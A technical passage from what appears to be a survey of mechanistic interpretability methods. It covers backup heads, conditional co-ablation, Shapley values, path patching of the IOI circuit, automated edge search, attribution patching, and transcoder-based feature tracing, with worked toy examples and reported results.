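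An AUC of 0.941 is less impressive when only eight of the 141 candidates are documented backups. The method's top eight heads included four of them, and its top twenty included about six. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be undocumented backups. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the method's top eight heads at their original outputs to stop those heads from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups instead.

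Conversely, some of the documented backups aren't really dormant. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating head 10.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 without the name movers, as expected of a backup. But the effects of ablating heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 changed by at most 0.02. These three heads contribute about the same amount whether or not the name movers are present, so a method that ranks heads by how much their effects grow is unlikely to rank them near the top.

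The effect of backups grows gradually as more heads are removed. When Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers, the backups' average effect on the logit difference rose from 0.046 to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a similar increase in Pythia-410M as ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt are removed one by one.

### Other models and cost

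No other model has a documented set of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a less direct test on eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and used the method to select ten more heads. They then ablated all fourteen and compared the damage with that from ablating the same four heads plus ten random ones.

Ablating the selected heads did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as ablating random heads across the eight models. In five of them, it also did more damage than ablating the next ten strongest induction heads. But the refined gradient estimate did slightly better, with an average factor of 6.9 compared with 6.7. Heads that were already active can also score well on this test if they matter for induction, so it is weak evidence of how well the method finds dormant backups in larger models.

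A more direct test removed a primary set and measured how much each head compensated. It covered four types of primary set, with three prompt formats for each. This compensation correlated positively with the method's ranking in eleven of the twelve cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The strong result for the documented IOI backups may therefore not extend to other mechanisms.

Scoring N candidates takes 2N + 1 runs over the prompts after the initial run on the intact model, or 283 for the IOI test. On a single GPU with 48 prompts, scoring took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Measuring only the pair interactions between candidates and name movers would take 567 runs for IOI, and this method recovered the backups slightly less well.

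One could apply the same steps to SAE features, using one known "left of" feature as the primary set and the other features active on the prompt as candidates. Gong and colleagues tested the method mainly on attention heads, so its accuracy for features is unknown.

### Choosing the primary set

The main limit of conditional co-ablation is that the analyst must already know a primary set. A partial set can be enough, since the AUC was still 0.94 with only one of the three name movers. Adding unrelated heads to the correct set lowered the AUC gradually, to 0.92 with one and 0.74 with four.

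The ranking is much worse, and can be misleading, when the primary set is wrong. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of effect on the output. When they used the 16 closest matches as primary sets, the average AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. This is good evidence that the method responds to the particular heads removed and not to damage in general.

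Single ablations may not identify a primary set to start from. In the earlier example of three features with a shared ceiling, each feature has zero effect when ablated alone, but taking any one as the primary set would raise the effect of each of the others to 1.4. The experimenter would have to try each feature in turn as the primary set, so the number of runs would grow with the square of the number of features.

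### Sharing out a joint effect with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, don't require a primary set. To calculate them, the experimenter removes the components one at a time in every possible order and records how much damage each removal adds. A component's Shapley value is the average damage its removal adds across all the orders. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) lists the method's attractive properties, including that the values add up to the joint effect and that a component that never makes a difference gets zero.

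In the example with one early head, c, and two later ones, a and b, removing c does 3.0 of damage unless a and b are both already gone. Removing c therefore does damage in four of the six possible orders, and its average over all six is 2.0. Removing a does damage only if b is gone and c is still present, which happens in one order, so its average is 0.5. The same applies to b, and the three values add up to 3.0. The nonzero values for a and b show that both heads are relevant, even though ablating either one alone does no damage.

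The number of combinations limits exact calculation to small sets. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses exact calculation to divide a head's importance among its query, key and value inputs, which takes eight combinations. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimated the values by sampling for Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed the classifier's accuracy.

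Another shortcut is to ignore interactions among three or more components. Each component's value is then its own effect plus half of each of its pair interactions. In the three-head example, the values would be 1.5 for a, 1.5 for b and 3.0 for c, which total 6.0, twice the joint effect. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses this shortcut to choose attention heads for removal, though it calculates the values from the entropy of attention patterns instead of ablation effects.

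Even exact Shapley values do not show the difference between a main component and its backup. If we treat the three name movers as one component and the eight backups as another, the name movers get 0.28 + 0.72/2 = 0.64 and the backups get 0.30 + 0.72/2 = 0.66. These values are almost equal, although the name movers directly contribute more than four times as much as the backups in the intact model.

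## Path patching: tracing an effect from one component to another

An interaction between two heads shows that the effect of one depends on the other, but not how the dependence arises. In the IOI circuit, the negative interactions between the S-inhibition heads and the earlier heads are consistent with a chain in which the earlier heads supply information to the later ones. Path patching tests for such a chain by changing only what one head passes to another.

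Ordinary activation patching can't, because its measured effect combines every route from the changed component to the output.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a sender A has the value 2 on the original prompt and 0 on a contrast prompt. An MLP, M, reads A, and the output is the sum of the two:

M = max(0, A − 0.5)

output = A + M

On the original prompt M is 1.5 and the output is 3.5. Setting A to 0 lowers the output to 0, so the total effect of A is 3.5. Setting M to its contrast value lowers the output by 1.5, which shows that M matters but not where M gets its signal. Path patching changes the value of A for one reader at a time:

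| What receives the new value of A | Contribution of A | Contribution of M | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| The output only | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| M only | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

The direct effect of A is 2.0, and its indirect effect through M is 1.5. They add up to the total effect here only because the output is a sum. If the output had a ceiling of 2.5, the direct effect would be 1.0, the indirect effect 0.5 and the total effect 2.5. The two effects would fall 1.0 short of the total because that part appears only when both routes change. Routes can therefore interact, as ablations can, and subtracting the direct effect from the total doesn't always give the effect of the indirect route alone.

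### The algorithm

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 in their study of the IOI task. Their version takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the contrast prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output replaced by its contrast value and every other attention head held at its original output. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
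4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

In step 3, holding the other heads fixed stops the change from reaching the receiver through them. In step 4, the sender is back at its original value, so any change in the logit difference must have come through the receiver. In the example, with M as the receiver, step 3 sets A to 0 and records an input of 0 for M. Step 4 restores A to 2, M outputs 0, and the final output is 2.0.

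The receiver can be the final output, an MLP or one input of an attention head. For the final output, the experimenter records the residual stream after the last layer. Step 3 then gives the answer, so step 4 is unnecessary. For an MLP, the input is the vector it reads at one token position. For a head, the experimenter tests the queries, keys and values separately.

A sender can affect a receiver only if the receiver reads from the position where the sender writes. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, and step 3 holds all the other heads fixed, so the sender's change stays at that position. A sender that writes at the last position can change the query of a later head there, but not the keys and values that this head reads from "Mary".

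Step 4 still mixes all the routes from the receiver onwards. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, isolate a single path all the way to the output. They calculate how much the sender's message changes, add that change to the next component's original input, and calculate how much that component's output changes in turn:

change in output = f(original input + change in input) − f(original input)

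They repeat this along the path and pass each change only to the next component. In the example, a change of −2 in A produces a change of −1.5 in M, and M passes only that −1.5 to the output. The number of complete paths grows exponentially with depth, so they search backwards from the output and extend a partial path only if its effect is large enough.

### Freezing MLPs or letting them recompute

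Wang and colleagues held the other heads fixed in step 3 but let the MLPs recompute. A "direct" effect in their sense therefore passes through no other attention head but may pass through any number of MLPs. In the example, the direct effect of A on the output is 3.5 by this definition, because M recomputes using the new value of A. The effect is 2.0 if the experimenter freezes M at 1.5.

Both definitions are valid, but figures measured under one aren't comparable with figures measured under the other. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the way a researcher divides the model into connected parts determines which interactions count as direct. The direct effects that McGrath and colleagues measured in Chinchilla count only what a layer itself adds to a logit, which corresponds to freezing everything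 else.

Letting MLPs recompute helps show which heads supply information to which others, while freezing them helps test whether an MLP transforms the information on the way. Running both versions takes little compute, and the difference between their results shows how much of the effect depends on the MLPs in between. This matters for relations because an MLP might combine two items into "left of", and a path with recomputed MLPs would count that step as part of a direct effect.

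The rescaling before each layer can also be held fixed or recomputed. Wang and colleagues recomputed it, so part of a head's effect on the output may come from a change in the length of the residual stream, as in the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda studied.

### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

For their contrast prompts, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence but replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was repeated. They started with the final output as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. They then used the heads with large effects as the receivers for the next round.

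| Receiver | Senders with large effects | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers |
| Final output, with the opposite sign | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name movers |
| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads at the second "John" | Two heads that attend to the first "John" | Duplicate-token heads |
| The same values | Two heads that attend to the word after the first "John" | Induction heads |
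| Keys of the induction heads at the word after the first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous-token heads |

Path patching shows that a head matters along a route, but not what the head does, so Wang and colleagues worked that out separately. The name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. When the researchers multiplied a name's vector by each name mover's weights, the name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

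They also skipped some possible tests. For the name movers, they patched paths only to the queries, reasoning that the values simply copy the name and that the keys at "Mary" hold little information about the task because the name comes so early in the sentence. For the S-inhibition heads, they tested all three inputs. The values mattered most, the keys less, and no head had a significant effect through the queries.

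Knowing that the S-inhibition heads feed the name movers' queries still leaves open what information they pass on. It could be the repeated name itself or the position where that name first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their values from altered sentences. The results fitted

logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. P is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the name information is intact, 0 if it comes from an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering it in those heads had at least 88% of the effect of altering it in the S-inhibition heads, and altering only the names had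 less than 8%. A search for a "John" feature would miss most of what travels along this route, because the heads mainly pass on where to look.

Path patching the intact model can miss routes that matter only after an ablation. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching to the output in the ablated model and found that other heads now had large direct effects. They gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight strongest that didn't already belong to another type. An experimenter who suspects redundancy can jointly ablate the known heads, then use path patching to find which other components affect the output.

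Researchers still use this backward search. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used it to identify four groups of heads in sequence. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) scored the connections between pairs of heads already known to matter for reasoning.

### Testing a stated set of paths

Wang and colleagues used path patching to search for heads. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, used it to test explanations. The researcher lists the paths that matter for a behaviour, then feeds the original prompt to those paths and the contrast prompt to all others. If the list is complete enough, the output should hardly change.

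To give each path its own input, they write the model as a function with a separate copy of the input for every path. In the earlier example, A has two copies:

output = A₁ + max(0, A₂ − 0.5)

Someone who claims that only the direct path matters keeps A₁ at 2 and sets A₂ to 0. The output is then 2.0 instead of 3.5, which leaves an unexplained effect of 1.5. The score is

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

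so this claim explains 1 − 1.5/3.5, or 57%. The claim that only the path through M matters explains 43%.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to induction in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, and an induction head in the second layer uses these marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. The researchers used this explanation to predict which paths should matter for the induction heads' queries, keys and values, and measured the effect on the model's loss over ordinary web text.

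| Paths in the explanation | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 28.2% |
| Also information about a token that reaches the induction heads through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also matches on the last few tokens, not only the last one | 55.2% |
| Also a tendency of one induction head to copy words that often repeat | 73.5% |

The standard explanation did better when tested on one input at a time, with 48.7% for the queries, 53.3% for the keys and 64.1% for the values. Testing all three together showed how much it left out. The later gains are less impressive than they look, because a list of all the paths explains 100% by definition. A researcher therefore has to weigh each gain against the number of paths added to achieve it.

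A high score also doesn't show that the list is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. With five components, any three that always agree decide the outcome, so a list of only those three fully explains the behaviour. The test measures whether the listed paths are sufficient, so it can miss redundant ones, as a single ablation can.

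The contrast prompt also affects which components path patching picks out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", with a number before the hyphen, and the model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6 or 6.1 lowered this to 82.5% or 83.9%, respectively. Giving the same heads a prompt with a different number left it at about 88%. These heads seem to respond to whether the token is a number, not to which number it is. Likewise, replacing "left" with "right" traces which relation a prompt expresses, while removing the relation may also pick out heads that respond to any relation.

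### Automated edge search

Researchers call the connections between components edges, and patching them one by one takes at least one run per edge, as *Beyond Patching* notes. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of a head and a head in a later layer. Each later head has three inputs, which makes 28,512 edges between heads before counting the MLPs.

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every edge intact and works backwards from the output. It replaces the value passing along each edge in turn with the value from a contrast prompt. If the KL divergence from the full model's output rises by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays replaced for the rest of the search. They tried it on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers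 had found by hand.

The circuit ACDC returns depends on its settings. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with values from contrast prompts, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one case, the order in which it tested the edges changed the outcome. This is expected when components can replace each other. If either of two heads can copy a name, ACDC can discard the first one it tests without affecting the output, and must then keep the second. Testing them in a different order could give a different but equally good circuit.

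### Estimating edge effects with gradients

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of every edge at once, using two forward runs and one backward pass. As in the gradient estimate for single features, they multiply the change in the value passing along an edge by the slope of the metric, which they take from the original prompt. For the edge from A to M in the earlier example, the slope is 1 and the estimated change is −2.0, although the true change is −1.5. If the slope were taken from the contrast prompt, where A is 0, it would be 0, and so would the estimated change. KL divergence can't serve as the metric because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so all its slopes there are zero.

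Ranking edges by their estimated effects can be useful even when the estimates are poor. Syed and colleagues compared the estimated and true effects of edges in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The two were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the true effects. Yet on two of three tasks, ranking edges by these estimates recovered the known circuits better than ACDC did. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that recovering a circuit depends more on the order of the edges than on the size of their effects. Syed and colleagues recommend using the estimates to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

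Averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts improves the estimate when the response is curved. Brunello and colleagues report scores for several methods from *MIB*, the interpretability benchmark. The score below measures how far the behaviour of the resulting circuits is from the full model's, so 0 is best.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5 | Multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 |
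|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gradient estimate averaged over several points | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Isolating complete paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Patching each edge worked well in GPT-2 small but did much worse than the gradient methods in Qwen2.5. Measuring each edge's effect accurately doesn't guarantee that the edges with the largest effects work well together. Isolating complete paths also did badly in Qwen2.5, which Brunello and colleagues attribute to a search that covered too few paths. In GPT-2 small, isolating complete paths recovered 97.5% of the components in the IOI circuit but only 47.6% of its edges.

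Newer methods have since scored higher. As of September 2026, the edge-level version of *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its scores by training, ranked first on the benchmark's leaderboard. Barez and colleagues describe one extension that scores edges between different token positions, which would suit relations, and another that finds a circuit for a single prompt.

Gradient estimates for whole components have the same weakness, and researchers have measured it more thoroughly. Zhang and Wang compared the estimated and true effects of the five most important components in several models, and expressed the average error as a share of the range of true effects. For IOI, the error was 18% in GPT-2 small and 20% in Llama-3.1-8B, but for factual recall in Llama it was 53%. Their second-order correction, recalculated at five points, lowered the two IOI errors to 3% and 4%, but the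 factual recall error only to 49%. The uncorrected estimate for head 4.11, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, was 4.4 times too small, which placed the head 27th instead of 7th.

To find such cases without patching everything, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order correction by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But this rule flagged 40% of all components, and about two-thirds of those were false alarms.

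A remedy that takes less compute is to make a few exact measurements and use them to correct the remaining estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that on a given prompt, the estimates for many components are wrong in the same direction. They patch a small sample of components, take the median error and add it to the estimates for the components they didn't patch. With the same running time, this reduced the error by 17 to 26% compared with using all the measurements to check the largest estimates. For average effects over many factual prompts, a separate correction for each component reduced the error by 75 to 79%.

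### Pruning heads before path patching

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, reduce the computation path patching requires by first discarding heads that are unlikely to matter. They score each head in two ways. The first combines the size of the head's weights with the size of its activations. The second replaces the activations with their difference between the original and contrast prompts, which favours heads that respond to the concept. They then run an automated form of path patching on the heads that either score selects, and do not consider MLPs.

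Pruning removed 56% of the heads on average, and the whole procedure needed 2.5 to 15 times fewer calculations than path patching on the full model. The table gives averages over four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Performance is the share of the logit difference that remains when only the circuit receives the original prompt.

| Task | Performance, full path patching | Performance, after pruning | Share of the original circuit's heads recovered | Share of selected heads in the original circuit |
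|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 82% | 72% | 66% | 86% |
| Number greater than another | 77% | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| Gendered pronouns | 76% | 73% | 52% | 65% |
| Induction | 82% | 81% | 62% | 69% |
| Python documentation | 56% | 49% | 61% | 83% |

Across all five tasks, performance averaged 70.4% with pruning and 74.6% without it. Andersen and colleagues report 76.0% for full path patching, but that figure includes some larger circuits from a separate experiment. Pruning reduced performance only modestly, but the pruned search missed more than a third of the heads that full path patching found. It is therefore reasonable for finding a working circuit but risky for finding every head that carries a relation.

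### Serial and parallel heads in label fixation

Path patching can also show that two important heads don't form a chain. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, May 2026) studies what happens when all the examples in a prompt have the same label. Liu gave Pythia-1B eight descriptions labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The model never preferred "dog", but it preferred "dog" 56% of the time when the examples included both labels.

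Two heads, 10.5 and 11.2, contributed most directly to the wrong label. If 10.5 acted through 11.2, patching the path between them should account for much of the effect. It accounted for 1.6%, so the two heads appear to contribute in parallel.

Liu then replaced the outputs of several heads with their values from a prompt with balanced labels, starting with the heads that had the largest individual effects. The table shows how much of the gap in the probability of "dog" this closed.

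| Heads patched together | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 10.5 | 16.7% |
| 10.5 and 8.0 | 39.1% |
| Those two, 7.2 and 10.4 | 87.6% |
| Those four and four more | 129.8% |

Four heads together closed more than four times as much of the gap as the strongest one alone, which Liu calls super-additive. This suggests that the heads reinforce each other, but they look more like separate contributors when their effects are measured in log-odds instead of the probabilities he used. The same increase in log-odds raises a probability less near 0 than near 50%. If we convert his results using the average probabilities he reports for the two kinds of prompt, 4.8% and 44.3%, the first head raises the log-odds of "dog" by about 0.9, the second by 0.7, and the next two by 0.9 between them.

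The path patching result covers only one pair, and head 11.2 isn't among the eight heads in the table. Heads 7.2 and 8.0 could still feed into heads 10.5 and 10.4, which are in a later layer. Patching the five paths between heads in different layers of this four-head group would show whether they do.

Liu also set the two heads with the largest direct contributions to zero, and the model still almost never answered "dog", perhaps because other heads provide the same signal.

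## Following a feature through attention and MLP layers

The senders in the IOI experiments were whole attention heads, but a single feature can be a sender too. The experimenter subtracts fᵢdᵢ at one token position, then feeds the changed residual stream to one later component and the original to every other component. The two can be any number of layers apart, because the feature's direction stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. A feature can also be the receiver, in which case the experimenter records how much its strength changes.

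### Two routes through an attention head

A feature can affect an attention head through the head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends, or through its values, which determine what it copies.

Let xₜ be the residual stream at the position the head writes to, and xₛ the stream at a position it might attend to. The head's attention score is

score(t, s) = xₜᵀBxₛ

where B combines the head's query and key weights. (In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, B also depends on the distance between the tokens.) If both vectors are written as sums of SAE features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one at each position:

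score(t, s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(t) fⱼ(s) · dᵢᵀBdⱼ + terms containing b or ε

The head then turns its scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

α(t, s) = exp(score(t, s)) / Σᵣ exp(score(t, r))

For the value route, let W combine the head's value and output weights, and let u be a direction that matters later, such as the one that raises the logit for "cup". Feature j at position s then adds this much along u:

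α(t, s) · fⱼ(s) · uᵀWdⱼ

Suppose a model is told that the cup is left of the plate and must name the object on the left. At the last position, one head attends to "cup" and "plate" and raises each word's logit by four times the attention weight on that word. A "left" feature at the last position and a "left-hand object" feature at "cup" together give "cup" an attention score of 2, while "plate" has a score of 0. This gives attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and a logit difference of 3.0.

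| Feature removed | Route | Fall in logit difference, attention recomputed | Fall, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" at the last position | Query | 3.0 | 0 |
| "Left-hand object" at "cup" | Key | 3.0 | 0 |
| "Cup" at "cup" | Value | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Many tracing methods freeze the attention pattern, treating each α as a constant, because the head's output is then a fixed weighted sum and the contributions of different features add up exactly. But a feature that acts only through queries or keys can affect the output only by changing α, so freezing α makes its measured effect zero. In the example, a trace with frozen attention would show that "cup" reached the output but would show no effect from "left".

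The "left" and "left-hand object" features also work in series, because the score contains their product. Removing either feature or both lowers the logit difference by 3.0.

### Why MLP layers are harder

Each neuron in an MLP applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum of everything in the residual stream. The effect of one feature therefore depends on which others are active, and a single feature usually affects many neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. Patching on that prompt does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish ones always do.

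Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, make the problem explicit by splitting an MLP's output into separate terms:

MLP(a + c) = MLP(a) + MLP(c) + compensation

The equation is exact only because the compensation term includes whatever depends on a and c together, which can't be attributed to either input alone.

Suppose an MLP output depends on two senders as

M = min(1, A + C)

with A = C = 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. Each input alone would give M = 1, and both together also give 1, so the compensation term is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Path patching from A to M leaves M = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, an effect of 0. Patching from C to M also has an effect of 0. Patching both paths gives M = 0, an effect of 1. Patching one sender at a time therefore has the same blind spot as ablating one feature at a time, even though it isolates the path perfectly.

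### Patching several senders together

Joint path patching changes only the third run of the four-run algorithm. In that run, the experimenter gives all the chosen senders their contrast values at once and records the receiver's input. If one sender comes before another, the later one keeps its contrast value and does not respond to the earlier one. In the example, the interaction between the two paths is 1.

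Thirty candidate senders form 435 pairs. One way to narrow the search is to also patch in the opposite direction, starting from the contrast prompt and restoring one sender at a time to its original value. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that replacement finds parts that are all needed together, while restoration finds parts that can substitute for one another.

| Receiver | Effect of replacing A | Effect of replacing both | Effect of restoring A |
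|---|---|---|---|
| A + C (adder) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| min(1, A + C) (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, A + C − 1) (AND) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this pattern to sort the edges of a circuit. They search once by restoration and once by replacement, then label an edge OR if only restoration finds it, AND if only replacement finds it, and adder if both do. Gradient estimates taken from the original prompt find no OR edges, because the slope there is zero.

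Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small. Removing one OR edge on the IOI task changed the output very little, but this is weak support, since they had labelled it OR partly because replacing it had little effect. Better evidence is that almost all the OR edges into a receiver came from components with the same role in the IOI circuit, while AND edges typically came from components with different roles. Removing the circuits found by searching in both directions also did more damage than removing equally large circuits found by replacement alone. The method will mislabel some adder edges if one search keeps many more edges than the other, so Chen and colleagues kept the numbers about equal.

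Searching in both directions can still miss a sender. If M needs any two of three senders, replacing one leaves enough and restoring one supplies too few, so neither changes M. An experimenter who suspects this can hold one sender at its contrast value while patching the others one at a time, which takes 29 runs for 30 candidates.

### Tools for tracing features

Patching every pair of features is impossible in practice, so tracing tools replace parts of the calculation with simpler ones. Several tools use a transcoder, a wide network with few active features, trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input.

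| Tool | What stays fixed | What is approximate | Where the missing signal goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature circuits | Nothing after the changed feature | The effect of each feature and edge, from gradients | An error node for each SAE and token position |
| Transcoder circuits | Attention weights | The MLP's output | The gap between MLP and transcoder |
| Attribution graphs | Attention weights and rescaling factors | The outputs of all the MLPs | An error node for each layer and token position |
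| Query-key attribution | Rescaling factors | The residual stream, as SAE features | Bias and error terms in the score |
| Parameter decomposition | Nothing | Which parts of the weights each token needs | A leftover matrix for each weight matrix |

### Sparse feature circuits and their error nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, train SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and MLP layers. They treat every feature and every SAE error as a node in a graph, estimate each node's effect by averaging gradients at ten points, and discard nodes below a threshold. To score a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average and calculate

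faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

where the three terms are the metric for the circuit, for a model with every node set to its average, and for the unmodified model.

In the small model Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Some of the nodes are errors and others are features. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, and removing a few feature nodes eliminated its performance even with every error left in place. Both kinds of node therefore seem necessary, as they would be if they worked in series. The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

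In the Gemma-2-2B experiment on subject–verb agreement mentioned earlier, the researchers looked more closely at what the error nodes do. The model had to choose a plural verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". They found that average faithfulness scores can mislead, because the score becomes extreme when the full and empty models perform almost equally. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83 across all prompts, but 0.53 across the third of prompts where the model was confident of the right verb. Within that third, the circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

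They then set the residual-stream errors at the last token to their averages in all but the last two layers, and restored selected features to their original values:

| Features restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| One "plural subject" feature in layer 18 | Almost no change |
| 25 features from layer 18 | About 0.6 |
| 25 features from layers 18 and 19 | About 0.8 |
| 3 features from layers 16 to 21 | About 1.0 |

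When they ablated the errors four layers at a time, those in layers 14 to 17 mattered most, and those from layer 18 onwards mattered very little. The researchers suggest that the errors hold intermediate steps which later layers turn into recognisable features. The results fit that account but don't establish what the errors contain. The restored features carry the number of the subject, which is almost the answer, so restoring them so late could repair many kinds of earlier damage. The experiment does show that a path between two features can pass through several layers of error nodes, so an experimenter who follows only the labelled features could miss it.

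### Transcoders

A transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it writes to the residual stream. If an earlier feature has strength z, its direct contribution to the input of a later feature is

z · (earlier decoder · later encoder)

Only z depends on the prompt. The second factor comes from the model's weights, so a researcher can calculate it once for all prompts and answer the question about Polish and English surnames without testing every case. The same paper extends the formula to attention heads but holds the attention weights fixed, so it covers only the path through the values.

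A transcoder could represent the A and C example with two features:

p = max(0, A + C) and q = max(0, A + C − 1), with M = p − q

On the original prompt, p = 2 and q = 1. The graph would show A and C each adding 1 to both features, so it would reveal both senders, which single path patching missed. But p raises M and q lowers it, so the contributions from A add up to 1 − 1 = 0, and so do those from C. Adding these totals would predict that removing both senders has no effect on M. In fact, M falls to 0, because q switches off as soon as either sender is removed. Finding both senders in the graph is therefore a reason to patch them together and measure their joint effect.

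Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula applies only when the later feature is already active, so it does not show that the earlier feature activated it. The formula also describes the transcoder, and it applies to the model only as far as the transcoder is accurate. The evidence on transcoders' accuracy conflicts. The transcoder paper found them at least as good as SAEs in three models, whereas the developers of the GemmaScope SAEs found them worse in six layers of Gemma-2-2B.

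### Attribution graphs

A feature that persists through many layers can appear again in each layer's transcoder, which makes the graph long and repetitive. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the model's top prediction stayed the same on about 50% of test prompts.

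To study one prompt, researchers freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors and add corrections for the transcoder's errors. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt only because of these corrections. In the resulting graph, edges show how much each feature adds to the input of each later one. The corrections appear as error nodes with no incoming edges, so the graph can show what an error node influences but not what produced it.

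In the 18-layer model, 61% of the weighted paths from the prompt to the output avoided error nodes, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features. The average path was also shorter, at 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, and Shi and colleagues note that a shorter path has fewer chances to pass through an error node. A second score, which counts edges instead of whole paths, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. The group also applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model from Anthropic, and judged the graphs satisfying on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

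Shorter paths may also be wrong. The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tests this on a tiny network built to calculate

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. Its eight active features formed a lookup table that went straight from the inputs to the answer. The training penalty encourages this, because a feature that is already active can write to further layers at little extra cost, while activating another feature costs more.

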